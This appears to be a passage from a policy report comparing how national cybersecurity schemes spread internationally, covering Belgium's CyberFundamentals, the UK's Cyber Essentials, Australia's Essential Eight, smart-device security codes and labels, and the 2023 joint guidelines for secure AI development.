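| Italy | Has its own binding measures, also built on NIST's framework | None known |

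Italy's own adaptation was already seven years old when CyFun appeared.

### What a co-owner gets

Belgium, Ireland and Romania jointly maintain the framework and its documents, which lets them offer it to more countries. Ireland contributed to the 2025 version before it had certified any organisations. A government that adopts NIST's framework can comment on drafts, but NIST decides what the next version contains.

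gov.ie's *New guidance and Cyber Fundamentals framework aim to simplify obligations* lists the Irish government's reasons for joining. The government wanted a compliance route that regulators in different sectors could share, and recognition of security measures across borders. It also expected to promote the scheme throughout the EU, because many multinational companies operate from Ireland.

Belgium also benefits from Romania's entry, which CCB says made it possible to submit the scheme to the European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of the national bodies that check whether certifiers are competent. Approval would give the scheme wider recognition. Belgium therefore seems to have needed partners to turn a national certificate into a European one, which would explain why it was willing to share ownership.

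CCB also promises that participating countries will automatically recognise one another's certificates. This mutual recognition would establish only that a certificate is genuine and its assessor competent. Each country would still decide what the certificate proves under its own law, so a Belgian certificate could be recognised in Ireland without creating a presumption of compliance there.

Large companies can also deal with these differences by writing a single policy. Jean-Marc Autret, who oversees the security of industrial systems at the French energy company EDF, told TheGreenBow that EDF had written one for all its sites in France, Italy and Belgium, meant to satisfy every national version of NIS2. A shared scheme probably matters more to medium-sized companies that cannot afford to do this, and to regulators who must compare thousands of organisations.

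### Why neighbours took up the Belgian version

NIST's framework was available in Ireland and Romania long before CyFun, but it was less useful to a regulator because it came without certificates or fixed targets. The CCB had already added both to CyFun, along with a self-assessment tool and rules for the companies that carry out assessments, and had matched the measures to NIS2. Another member state could adopt the whole package without first deciding how companies should use NIST's list of outcomes to show that they comply with European law.

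Ireland also valued the scheme's link to NIST's framework. Its announcement describes the scheme as European but built on that framework, so that it serves both EU requirements and global practice.

CCB credits Belgium's success as a relatively small country to a pragmatic approach, which it contrasts with the bureaucracy of other countries. But its account of NIS1 shows that small countries can stall too. Belgium's size may also have helped because neighbours might be more willing to share a scheme with it than to accept one from a dominant state, though neither the Irish nor the Belgian government has given this as a reason.

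NIS2's deadline is a rival explanation. Every member state had to tell thousands of organisations how to comply by the same date, so governments in a hurry might have adopted any scheme that was ready. This explanation has some merit. Joseph Stephens, director of resilience at Ireland's NCSC, said that working out how so many businesses could demonstrate compliance was a core challenge. Without NIS2 there would also have been little demand for a compliance certificate, and CCB might not have written CyFun.

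But the deadline applied to all 27 member states, and few of them chose the Belgian scheme. TheGreenBow counted 17 with finished NIS2 laws in late 2025, or 16 without Belgium. The only foreign adopters CCB named at the time were Croatia, Ireland and Romania, and Ireland did not yet have a law. If that list was complete, at least 14 of the 16 wrote their rules without CyFun. The deadline also doesn't explain the timing well. Romania announced its partnership after passing its law, and Ireland joined the scheme months after the deadline but still didn't pass a law that year. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) listed France and Portugal among the other late countries in August 2025, yet neither had adopted CyFun by then.

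ISO/IEC 27001 was also ready, and it was older and better known than CyFun, with certifiers around the world already working with it. Ireland accepts it but chose CyFun for its national certification scheme. The deadline therefore explains why governments were looking for a scheme in 2025 much better than it explains which one they picked. No other member state offered its neighbours shared ownership of a competing scheme, so it is hard to know whether Ireland and Romania wanted Belgium's measures in particular or would have joined any scheme that gave them a say.

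## The UK's Cyber Essentials and Australia's Essential Eight

No foreign government appears to have adopted the UK's Cyber Essentials, which has run since June 2014, or Australia's Essential Eight, first published in 2017. Nor does any appear to accept the British certificate as proof of compliance with its own rules. Other governments had ample opportunity to notice both schemes, since the UK and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Belgium, by contrast, took about two years to bring a first foreign government into CyberFundamentals.

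### What the schemes require

Cyber Essentials has five technical controls against common attacks from the internet: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. An organisation fills in an online assessment, a board member signs it off, and a certifier reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The certificate lasts 12 months, but it shows only that the organisation's systems met the requirements on the day of issue. IASME, which runs the scheme, made this explicit in its *Important Update* on the rules for April 2026.

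The Essential Eight is a list of eight defences from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. They include prompt patching, regular backups and limits on macros, which are small programs embedded in Microsoft Office documents. An organisation gets a maturity level from 0 to 3 for each defence, and its overall level is the lowest of the eight.

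In 2014, the British government began requiring suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials certification for central government contracts that meet certain criteria, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. Since July 2022, the Australian government has instead required its own departments, and other agencies that are legally part of the government, to reach Level 2 on all eight strategies in the Essential Eight.

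### Names, controls and certificates abroad

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a Cyber Essentials mark in 2022, eight years after the British scheme of the same name, so its officials very probably knew of the earlier scheme. Both schemes cover access control, secure configuration, malware and updates. Singapore also asks for backups and an incident response plan. In April 2025 the agency extended the mark to cloud services, AI and industrial control systems (*CSA’s Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security*, 2025).

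None of this shows that Singapore worked from the British text, since any short list of basic defences would include passwords and updates. BSI, the British standards body, is one possible channel. It says it has sat on the Singapore agency's standards working group since 2021, but the group had other industry members too, and BSI promotes Singapore's mark to customers as part of its own business.

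Singapore seems to have followed the British in using public purchasing. Its Cyber Security Agency said in 2025 that the mark might soon become a condition of government contracts, and offered small firms 70% co-funding for consultants to help them earn it. BSI's *CSA SG Cyber Safe* also describes special versions for IT vendors and for organisations affected by Singapore's Health Information Bill.

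Singapore and the UK have announced no agreement to recognise each other's Cyber Essentials certificates, so a British software firm that wants the Singaporean mark would apparently have to apply like any other company. Singapore does have a mutual recognition agreement for the Cyber Trust mark, a sister scheme to Cyber Essentials, but it is with an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance. According to the agency's *Summary of Initiatives to Help Organisations Enhance Cybersecurity*, the two sides first compared their requirements and controls systematically. Other governments do recognise Singapore's label for consumer devices.

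Canada launched CyberSecure Canada, a certification programme for small and medium-sized organisations, in 2019. It shares with the British scheme the idea that a small firm should have a short list of defences and a way to prove it uses them. It has its own name, certificate and format, with 13 control areas that include staff training and backups.

There is even less evidence that the Essential Eight has spread to other countries. CISA's *ACSC Releases Updated Essential Eight Maturity Model* (2019), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, reported Australia's update and described the model's purpose. This is a mention, the weakest degree of spread. There may be other mentions, but a government that had based its own rules on the Essential Eight would have had little reason to hide it.

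A few foreign companies may hold the British certificate without any encouragement from their governments. IASME listed 25,475 certified organisations in April 2023 and recorded 842 of them, about 3%, as "rest of the world/unknown". Some of those could be British firms with a missing address.

### Uptake and effect in Britain

Cyber Essentials has grown steadily in the UK, from 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of government data by a security company that supports the scheme, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, almost 20% more than the year before. About a third of the holders also passed Cyber Essentials Plus.

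CyberSmart estimates that the certificates cover about 52% of large employers, 24% of medium-sized ones, 7.4% of small ones and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. These figures are probably too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates, and because CyberSmart includes certificates held by public bodies and charities but divides by the number of businesses alone. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put the share at under 1% in 2024 by dividing by all eligible organisations, of which there are more than five million, most with no employees. Both estimates are defensible, and by either one most small firms have no certificate.

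The government's supplier rule seems to have brought many organisations in. In a government-commissioned survey for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% of current and former holders gave government contracts as the main reason they first got certified. In certificate records for the year to June 2026, only about 11% of applicants cited a government contract and another 12% cited a commercial one. The most common reason was to reassure customers. The records include renewals, which may explain much of the gap, as an organisation may join to win a contract and renew for other reasons. CyberSmart puts the renewal rate at 85% to 90%.

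It is harder to establish whether certified organisations suffer fewer attacks. Between October and December 2023, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. 82% of the holders were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own grasp of cybersecurity, which led the consultants to suspect overconfidence.

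The two groups are also hard to compare. IASME and its certifiers passed the survey link to holders, so satisfied customers may well have answered more often. The consultants telephoned 8,845 organisations for the comparison group and got 491 responses, a rate of 6%. They considered studying organisations before and after certification, which would have been a better test, but a comparison group was quicker. They did not try to measure the number of successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. Of the holders asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, 8% had noticed a reduction and 57% found it too difficult to gauge.

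Many holders also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, their certificates mostly document security that would have existed anyway. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, provides better evidence for the controls themselves. It found that the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, and that none were mitigated without them. This is a good reason to choose these five, but it doesn't show how well certified firms maintain them.

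Supporters of Cyber Essentials most often cite insurance data. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. In October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim and that the government could now prove the scheme works.

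That is too strong. The minister gave no method, and the government has not explained how far the insurer adjusted for its customers' size, sector or general caution. Organisations that get certified probably also train their staff, which could itself reduce claims. The percentage could also be unreliable if there were few claims. In a hypothetical example, if 2,000 uncertified customers made 50 claims and 2,000 certified ones made ten, the certified group would have made 80% fewer. With four claims instead of ten, it would have made 92% fewer.

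The British agency's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* also describe a wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus and saw about 80% fewer security incidents. Again, there is no sign of a comparison group. All this evidence suggests that the controls help, and it would be surprising if firewalls and prompt updates did nothing, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

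### Compliance in Australia

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) has the best data on the Essential Eight, from a survey of government bodies. The table shows the share of these bodies that reported Level 2 or higher in the financial years ending in June 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Strategy | What it involves | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Install vendors' security fixes in time | 44% | 45% | 56% |
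| Patch operating systems | The same for operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Ask for at least two proofs of identity | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Let few people change how systems work | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application control | Run only approved programs | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Run only macros that someone has checked | 64% | 68% | 81% |
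| User application hardening | Remove or limit risky functions | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | Keep copies of systems and data | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| All eight | Overall Level 2 | 25% | 15% | 22% |

The share of bodies passing all eight strategies cannot exceed the share passing the weakest one, which in 2025 was multi-factor authentication at 34%. Since 22% passed all eight, about two-thirds of the bodies that passed on authentication also passed on the other seven. Authentication therefore looks like the main obstacle.

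In November 2023, ASD tightened the requirement to insist on login methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a login. Some agencies had been relying on weak factors such as security questions. The drop from 54% to 23% reflects the new standard much more than any decline in security. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, ASD official Chris Horlyck confirmed that such changes had made agencies appear to go backwards.

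The 22% also includes bodies that don't have to reach Level 2. Of the 180 that answered, 101 were required to reach it. About 40 bodies passed in all, so even if all of them were among the 101, about 60% of those required to reach Level 2 still fell short three years after the requirement took effect.

The true figure could be worse, because the agencies rate themselves. ASD's specialists assessed only seven high-priority bodies that year. A 2021 Australian National Audit Office audit of seven agencies found that none had fully implemented the four strategies that were mandatory at the time. ASD does not name the agencies in its survey, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check the answers. The survey measures whether agencies follow the list, but provides little evidence on whether those that do suffer fewer break-ins.

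### Why neither scheme travelled far

One of the Essential Eight's strategies is specific to Microsoft Office, and Level 2 also requires agencies to use a list of programs that Microsoft recommends blocking. Horlyck told iTnews that ASD had designed the framework for computers on an organisation's own premises, before cloud services became common, and that its controls fit the cloud poorly. ASD launched a replacement, the Essentials, on 15 October 2026, with separate chapters for enterprise IT, industrial systems and the cloud. ASD plans to retire the Essential Eight by about mid-2028. The new series focuses more on outcomes, which moves Australia closer to NIST's approach.

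This is a good explanation of why the Essential Eight became dated, but a less convincing one of why other governments did not adopt it. Canadian and French ministries also used Microsoft Office, and in 2017 they too kept many computers on their own premises. It also does not help explain why Cyber Essentials, which names no product, spread no further as an official scheme.

The way Cyber Essentials is administered may have hindered its spread abroad. Since April 2020 IASME alone has run the scheme, through more than 340 certifiers it licenses. A foreign government that wanted to use it would have had to send its companies to a British operator or build its own system, and Singapore and Canada each built their own. Belgium's CyberFundamentals also began with a national administrator, but Belgium offered its partners joint ownership. There is no sign that the UK made a similar offer.

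ISO/IEC 27001 was a strong competitor to Cyber Essentials, because a company that sells in several countries has good reason to choose a certificate that customers in all of them recognise. But the two are not substitutes. Of 53 organisations that Pye Tait Consulting found with ISO certification but not Cyber Essentials, 42% met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a government could have found a use for both. Belgium accepted ISO certificates and still found partners for its own scheme, so competition from ISO can't by itself stop a national scheme from spreading.

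The lack of legal demand abroad seems more important. The British procurement rule encourages companies to get certified if they want to sell to the British government, but it gives other governments no reason to adopt the scheme. For most of the scheme's life, few foreign laws made ordinary companies prove that they had basic security. Even NIS1 reached very few organisations in Belgium. The UK had already left the EU when NIS2 created that demand across the bloc. Cyber Essentials was also too narrow for the directive, which expects organisations to handle incidents and keep operating through them, because none of its five controls covers backups or incident response. A member state that chose the British scheme would have had to write the missing requirements itself, whereas CyberFundamentals already included them.

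This comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of joint ownership, because the Belgian scheme had both advantages and the British scheme had neither. Singapore is a partial check, because its government had no need to comply with NIS2 and still wanted a baseline certificate for small firms. This shows some demand outside the EU, which Singapore met with a scheme it controls.

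## The UK code for consumer smart devices

The UK had much more success abroad with a code for smart devices than with Cyber Essentials. In October 2018 it published voluntary guidelines for companies that make internet-connected cameras, speakers, toys and other household products. A European standards body turned them into a standard within two years. Three of the 13 guidelines have since become law in the UK and Australia, two of them in a weaker form. Singapore, which later wrote guidance on AI agents, built a labelling scheme on the European standard and has signed recognition agreements with five governments. But Finland has ended its label, and the United States has struggled to start one.

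### From a British code to a European standard

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre began the work that led to this code in December 2016. Two months earlier, attackers had used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and other devices, to flood an internet company with traffic and knock popular websites offline. DCMS consulted more than 100 companies, academics, consumer groups and foreign governments, and published a draft in March 2018. It published the final version, *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), on 14 October. IoT is short for "internet of things", meaning everyday objects with an internet connection.

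DCMS accurately presented the guidelines as a collection of widely accepted good practice. Its *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (2018) compares the code with around 100 documents from nearly 50 organisations, though DCMS warned that the matches were only indicative. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry association, had already made 159 matching recommendations in a single document. The EU's cybersecurity agency had made 66 in one document, and Microsoft 12. So there was already broad agreement on the topics, and similar advice in another country need not have come from the UK. The UK's contribution was to condense almost 4,000 pages into 13 short guidelines and put the three most urgent first.

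The UK government was already trying to make the code international the day it published it. It explained in *Government response to the Secure by Design informal consultation* (2018) that a smart device can contain parts from many countries, so national action alone would have little effect on manufacturers. It had therefore taken the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), where companies and public agencies write technical standards together. The 53 Commonwealth countries had also agreed in April 2018 to work towards similar approaches to connected devices.

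ETSI released a technical specification, TS 103 645, on 19 February 2019, only four months after the code (ETSI, 2019). In June 2020 it followed with a full European standard, EN 303 645, which also has 13 provisions (ETSI, 2020). National standards bodies vote on a European standard, so it carries more weight than a specification.

The standard was easier for other governments to use than a British policy document would have been. It drew on publications besides the code, and foreign officials helped write it. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, says it played an active role in the drafting. The UK could also keep working on the standard after Brexit, because ETSI is not an EU body.

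### Why the law covers only three guidelines

By October 2018 the British government already wanted parts of the code to become law. In May 2019 it asked for views on three options:

- Option A would let shops sell only devices with a security label, on which the manufacturer would state the product's strengths and weaknesses.
- Option B would let them sell only devices that met the top three guidelines, on passwords, vulnerability reports and updates.
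- Option C would let them sell only devices with a label showing that they met all 13.

The government recommended Option A, but the 60 written responses helped change its mind. According to DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020), many respondents thought that shops would refuse to stock a product whose label disclosed its security failings. Others objected that an insecure device could stay on sale as long as its label admitted the problem. DCMS also had a survey of 6,482 consumers, in which 72% of those who did not rank security among their four main considerations said they expected devices on sale to have it already. Such people are unlikely to study a label. The government shelved the voluntary label it had planned as a first step and kept the top three guidelines as a legal minimum.

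Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. The government set out the three requirements in regulations in 2023, and they took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code was published.

*Security change for good in the Internet of Things* (2018), a post on the security specialist David Rogers's blog by someone involved in drafting the code, says the drafters discussed the order of the guidelines at length and put these three first because they expected them to do the most good. Mirai had shown why passwords mattered, since it took over devices by trying factory passwords that thousands of units shared. The post also argues that Mirai would not have had its huge impact if the guidance had been in place. That would be true only if manufacturers had followed it, which a voluntary code could not ensure.

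DCMS doubted that manufacturers would follow the code voluntarily. It pointed to a 2018 review of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK, in which more than 90% lacked a comprehensive programme for handling reports of security flaws. This is good evidence that the market had a problem, but weak evidence that the code had failed, because manufacturers had had little or no time to act on it.

There were also practical reasons for a short list. DCMS accepted that some of the guidelines don't apply to every device. For example, a smart plug that stores no personal data has none for its owner to delete. The top three are also easy to check, though DCMS did not give this as a reason. Anyone can look for a contact address or an end date on a website, but checking whether a camera rejects malicious input means testing its software. Ease of checking matters more when manufacturers assess their own products,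 as they do under the British rules.

Existing law is a less convincing explanation of why the new rules covered only the top three guidelines. In 2018 the government matched ten of the 13 guidelines with data protection and consumer laws already in force. But those ten included two of the top three, and the new rules left out two of the three guidelines that had no match.

| Guideline in the 2018 code | What the UK and Australian device rules require | Existing UK law the government matched with it |
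|---|---|---|
| 1. No default passwords | Each device has a unique password or the user sets one | Consumer rights |
| 2. Implement a vulnerability disclosure policy | Publish a way to report security problems | None |
| 3. Keep software updated | Publish how long updates will continue | Unfair trading |
| 4. Store credentials securely | Nothing | Data protection |
| 5. Communicate securely | Nothing | Data protection |
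| 6. Minimise exposed attack surfaces | Nothing | Consumer rights |
| 7. Ensure software integrity | Nothing | None |
| 8. Protect personal data | Nothing | Data protection |
| 9. Make systems resilient to outages | Nothing | Data protection |
| 10. Monitor system telemetry data | Nothing | Data protection |
| 11. Make it easy to delete personal data | Nothing | Data protection |
| 12. Make installation and maintenance easy | Nothing | None |
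| 13. Validate input data | Nothing | Data protection |

The rules also require less than the code does on its top three guidelines. Only the password rule changes the device itself. The code tells manufacturers to keep software updated, while the law makes them state how long they will do so but sets no minimum period. Manufacturers must publish a way to report flaws, but the law sets no deadline for fixing them.

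A cheap camera could send its video unencrypted, against guideline 5, and still comply with the device rules, as long as it had a unique password, and its manufacturer listed a contact address on its website and promised three months of updates. Data protection law might apply to the manufacturer, but mainly if the manufacturer handles the video itself.

Several respondents had asked for more of the 13 guidelines to be made compulsory, and one warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies would follow only the three that were. DCMS replied that the three were a first stage and that it intended to add others. In October 2025 the law still had only three requirements.

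Narrowing the code to three short rules helped countries converge on specific requirements, which rarely happened with NIST's framework. The rules are easy to copy almost word for word and hard for a legislature to object to. But the countries that copied them stopped at the same low standard, a little above having no rules.

### Australia follows the short list

Under a 2024 act, Australia's rules apply to smart devices made on or after 4 March 2026. The Department of Home Affairs' factsheet *Security standards for smart devices* acknowledges that the rules closely follow the first three principles of EN 303 645 and the British regulations of 2023. This acknowledgement is better evidence of borrowing than similar wording would be.

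Even so, a device can be covered in one country and not in the other. The British law covers smartphones, but Australia exempts them, along with laptops, desktop computers and tablets. Australia also exempts anything made before the starting date, so a shop can still sell a camera made on 3 March 2026 with a default password. Manufacturers must provide a statement of compliance for each product and keep it for five years. If the regulator finds a problem and persuasion fails, the government can issue a compliance notice, then a stop notice, then a recall notice.

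In July 2019, Australia promised in a joint statement of the Five Eyes governments to align its approach to device security with those of its partners. The rules came more than six years later, so the statement alone can't have had much effect. Australia's habit of borrowing from the UK may matter as much. On 20 October 2025 it also published a voluntary code for app stores and developers, which mirrors a British one, according to the UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers*. But Australia does not borrow every UK scheme, as it never adopted Cyber Essentials.

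### Few followers in Europe

Few European governments acted on EN 303 645, although it was free to download and had formal standing across Europe. In 2022 the research firm Cullen International surveyed 17 European countries and found that only Finland, Germany and the UK had introduced security requirements for consumer smart devices, all based on EN 303 645. The UK was preparing to make its requirements compulsory, while the Finnish and German ones were voluntary.

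The other 14 had not used the standard in the two years it had been available. They may not have cared much about insecure smart devices, but they also had a good reason to wait. The European Commission was preparing binding rules for wireless devices across the EU, which would have made any national scheme short-lived. The survey doesn't show how much each reason mattered, but it does show that agreement on a standard is not enough to make governments require it.

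### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020, the year the UK shelved its own label. The scheme avoided the problem that had worried British respondents, because its label shows only what a product has achieved. A device that passes gets one to four asterisks, and a device that fails gets no label.

The levels build on one another, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025). Level 1 requires the top three provisions of EN 303 645, and Level 2 requires all of the standard's mandatory provisions. At Level 3, the manufacturer must also have designed the product with security in mind from the start, and an approved independent laboratory examines its software. At Level 4, a laboratory tries to break into the device.

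The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which must have at least Level 1 to be sold for use in Singapore. The government wrote that requirement into its telecommunications rules. Routers are a sensible place to start, since a household's other devices connect through them. By October 2025 manufacturers had applied for labels for more than 950 products and received over 800. Some of those labels were for routers, so the total overstates voluntary uptake.

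The UK and Australia made a small part of the standard compulsory for most smart devices and left the rest as advice. Singapore made the same part compulsory for only one type of product, but gave companies a reason to do more and a way to prove that they had.

### What the recognition agreements cover

In 2021, the Finnish and Singaporean authorities agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels, which Traficom describes as the first such agreement in the world. Germany had joined by March 2024, when Singapore signed a similar arrangement with an industry body, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which has its own label for smart-home products. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels* (2024), the aim is to reduce duplicated testing and manufacturers' costs. South Korea followed, then the UK and Japan, whose agreements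 took effect on 1 January and 1 June 2026 respectively.

Under the agreement between Singapore and the UK, the British authorities treat any product with a Singaporean label as meeting British law, but the manufacturer of a product that meets British law must still apply for Singapore's Level 1, through a simpler process. This difference is reasonable because the Singaporean label can represent much more than the British rules require. British manufacturers also assess themselves, so most have no independent test result that Singapore could accept for a higher level.

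Japan's agreement with Singapore also requires a manufacturer with one country's label to apply for the other's. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026), the application process is streamlined, which saves time and repeated tests.

Still, these agreements go further than anything governments have achieved with NIST's framework, where nobody accepts anybody else's profile. A common standard made them possible, since Finland and Singapore had both started from EN 303 645 and could compare their labels item by item. Recognition is also easier for devices because a camera is the same in Helsinki and Singapore, whereas an organisation's security depends on staff and habits that vary between offices.

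On 23 October 2025, Singapore brought 11 governments together in the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) lists the other members as Australia, Brunei, Canada, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. One reason for forming the group is to avoid needing many agreements between pairs of countries. Eleven members would need 55 such agreements for each to recognise every other, instead of one shared arrangement.

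The British government announced that devices meeting common standards "will be accepted by more and more international markets". The members described the initiative more cautiously, as a forum for cooperation, and said they intended to consider a common approach to requirements. This does not oblige any of them to accept a foreign label. Their national policies also differ. Australia has compulsory rules, Japan has a voluntary label, and Finland had ended its label less than three months before it joined.

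### Why Finland gave up its label

Traficom launched its label in 2019, with the Finnish companies Cozify, DNA and Polar taking part. The label was stricter than the lower levels of Singapore's scheme, because an outside assessor had to check every product and Traficom reviewed each one annually. The agency's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, had adapted the requirements from a draft of EN 303 645.

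Traficom gave the label to only 27 devices, according to a government bill submitted to the Finnish Parliament. About 40% of applications failed because of product defects, which implies roughly 45 applications in all. The tests seem to have had some value, since they caught defects in products whose manufacturers believed they were ready. But the small number of applications suggests that most companies saw too little benefit in a voluntary test they might fail.

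The bill gives EU law as a main reason for ending the scheme. As Traficom had announced, wireless devices placed on the EU market since 1 August 2025 that connect to the internet have had to meet security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. These requirements protect communications networks and users' privacy, and reduce the risk of fraud. The Finnish label expired on 31 July 2025, the day before they took effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software as well as hardware, will take over when it applies in full on 11 December 2027. Traficom (2026) reports that the Commission will repeal the radio rules on the same day to avoid overlap.

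A voluntary label is of little use to a manufacturer that must meet similar requirements anyway to sell its product. Finland's withdrawal therefore does not mean that its government lost interest in device security. Traficom had even lobbied for the planned EU certification scheme to match the Finnish requirements closely, so that labelled products would meet most of the new requirements.

EU law can't be the whole explanation, though. It also binds Germany, yet when Singapore's agency listed its partners in March 2026, it noted the end of the Finnish label but no such change to Germany's. The Finnish bill cites EU rules as one reason "among others" without naming the rest. The cost of running a testing scheme for 27 products is plausibly one of them.

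The EU did not make EN 303 645 itself compulsory either. EU product laws rely on harmonised standards, which the Commission requests, and products that meet them can be presumed to comply with the law. In slides from 2021, ETSI suggested that EN 303 645 could inform such a standard. The Commission later delayed the radio rules by a year to give experts time to prepare the standards. A company that meets EN 303 645 has therefore done much of the work needed to sell in the EU, but it can't assume that it complies with EU rules. Nor can a company that meets only the three British rules, because the EU requires protections for personal data that the British device rules leave out.

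Two groups of countries have taken part of their approach from the British code. The UK and Australia share a short list of rules, which Singapore accepts as its lowest level. The 27 EU members share a longer list, enforced across a single market that most large manufacturers want to sell in. A manufacturer that builds one model for the world may well follow the EU's list, in which case British and Australian buyers would get better security than their own laws require.

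### The American label

The United States also planned a label for smart devices, the US Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, created it in 2024 as a voluntary scheme for wireless consumer products. The FCC owns the scheme, but private organisations called label administrators run it, with one leading the others.

The scheme lost its lead administrator in December 2025. On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies smart devices. The FCC's notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), gives no reason for the previous administrator's departure. The FCC said its staff were still reviewing the predecessor's recommendations on standards and testing, and would then ask the public for comments.

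The FCC spends no federal money on the scheme, so the ioXt Alliance, which runs it, has to share the costs with the other administrators and accept the risk of a loss. The mark is fragile because administrators can recover their costs only if manufacturers pay for labels, and manufacturers have little reason to do so before shoppers know the mark. Singapore's scheme had a guaranteed first group of customers because routers could not be sold without the label.

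Politics has affected the scheme too. FCC (2026) describes a "greater emphasis on national security" under its chairman, Brendan Carr, and looks forward to working with the ioXt Alliance to finalise implementation. So in April 2026, about two years after the FCC created the mark, the rules for earning it were still unfinished. The United States had signed the same 2019 statement on device security as the UK and Australia, but it is not a member of the labelling initiative and had no working label for other countries to recognise.

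## The first guidance on AI security, 2023 to 2026

The nearest precedent for guidance on AI agents is the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a short voluntary text that agencies from 18 countries signed on 27 November 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work with CISA, its American counterpart. Most signatories have made little visible use of the guidelines, but the UK turned them into a national code and then into a European standard in just over two years. NIST's separate framework for AI risk spread through crosswalks with Asian documents and references in American state laws, one of which no longer exists.

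### Who signed and who helped

The document lists 23 agencies, matching CISA's (2023) count. The United States had three, Estonia, Japan and Poland had two each, and the other 14 countries had one each. Some official accounts differ. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* leaves out one of the Polish bodies, and the British government later wrote of 19 international partners.

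All the G7 countries signed, as did Chile and Nigeria. China did not, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit less than four weeks earlier. Belgium, Ireland and Finland, which all matter in the spread of other frameworks, did not sign either.

The guidelines list 17 organisations as contributors. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. Amazon and Meta are not listed. The other six are universities and research institutes, including RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. All 17 are American or British, so the agencies of the other 16 countries signed a text that none of their own companies or institutes had officially helped to write.

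The guidelines have four parts, which follow the life of an AI system: secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Each part describes what a well-run provider does. For example, it models the threats to its system, keeps track of its models and data, and tests a system before release. The guidelines set no deadlines or numerical targets.

The guidelines barely cover AI agents. One line in the design section deals with AI components that trigger actions, such as changing files, and advises "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions". The guidelines also recommend least privilege, but as a way to limit who can use a system's functions. This emphasis was reasonable in 2023 because most people used AI to produce text.

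Some of the advice is expensive for the companies that contributed. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain and to supply high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. The text therefore does not simply suit the contributors, though nobody outside the process knows what they asked for.

### What signing led to

Signing the guidelines committed an agency only to endorsing them, though NCSC and CISA promised to review them regularly, according to Claire W in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*. The clearest reuse came from the Five Eyes countries, which already worked together most closely. In April 2024 their agencies published joint advice on deploying AI systems, which expanded on the last two of the guidelines' four parts. In 2026 they published a joint text on AI agents.

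Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. They have five stages. The first four (planning and design, development, deployment, and operations and maintenance) correspond closely to the joint guidelines, and the fifth is end of life. The match is good evidence that the two documents share a structure, but it is weaker evidence of borrowing, because engineers had long divided software projects in much the same way.

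France, a close partner, also signed, but its agency did not keep the structure. It organised its April 2024 recommendations on generative AI into three phases (training, integration and production).

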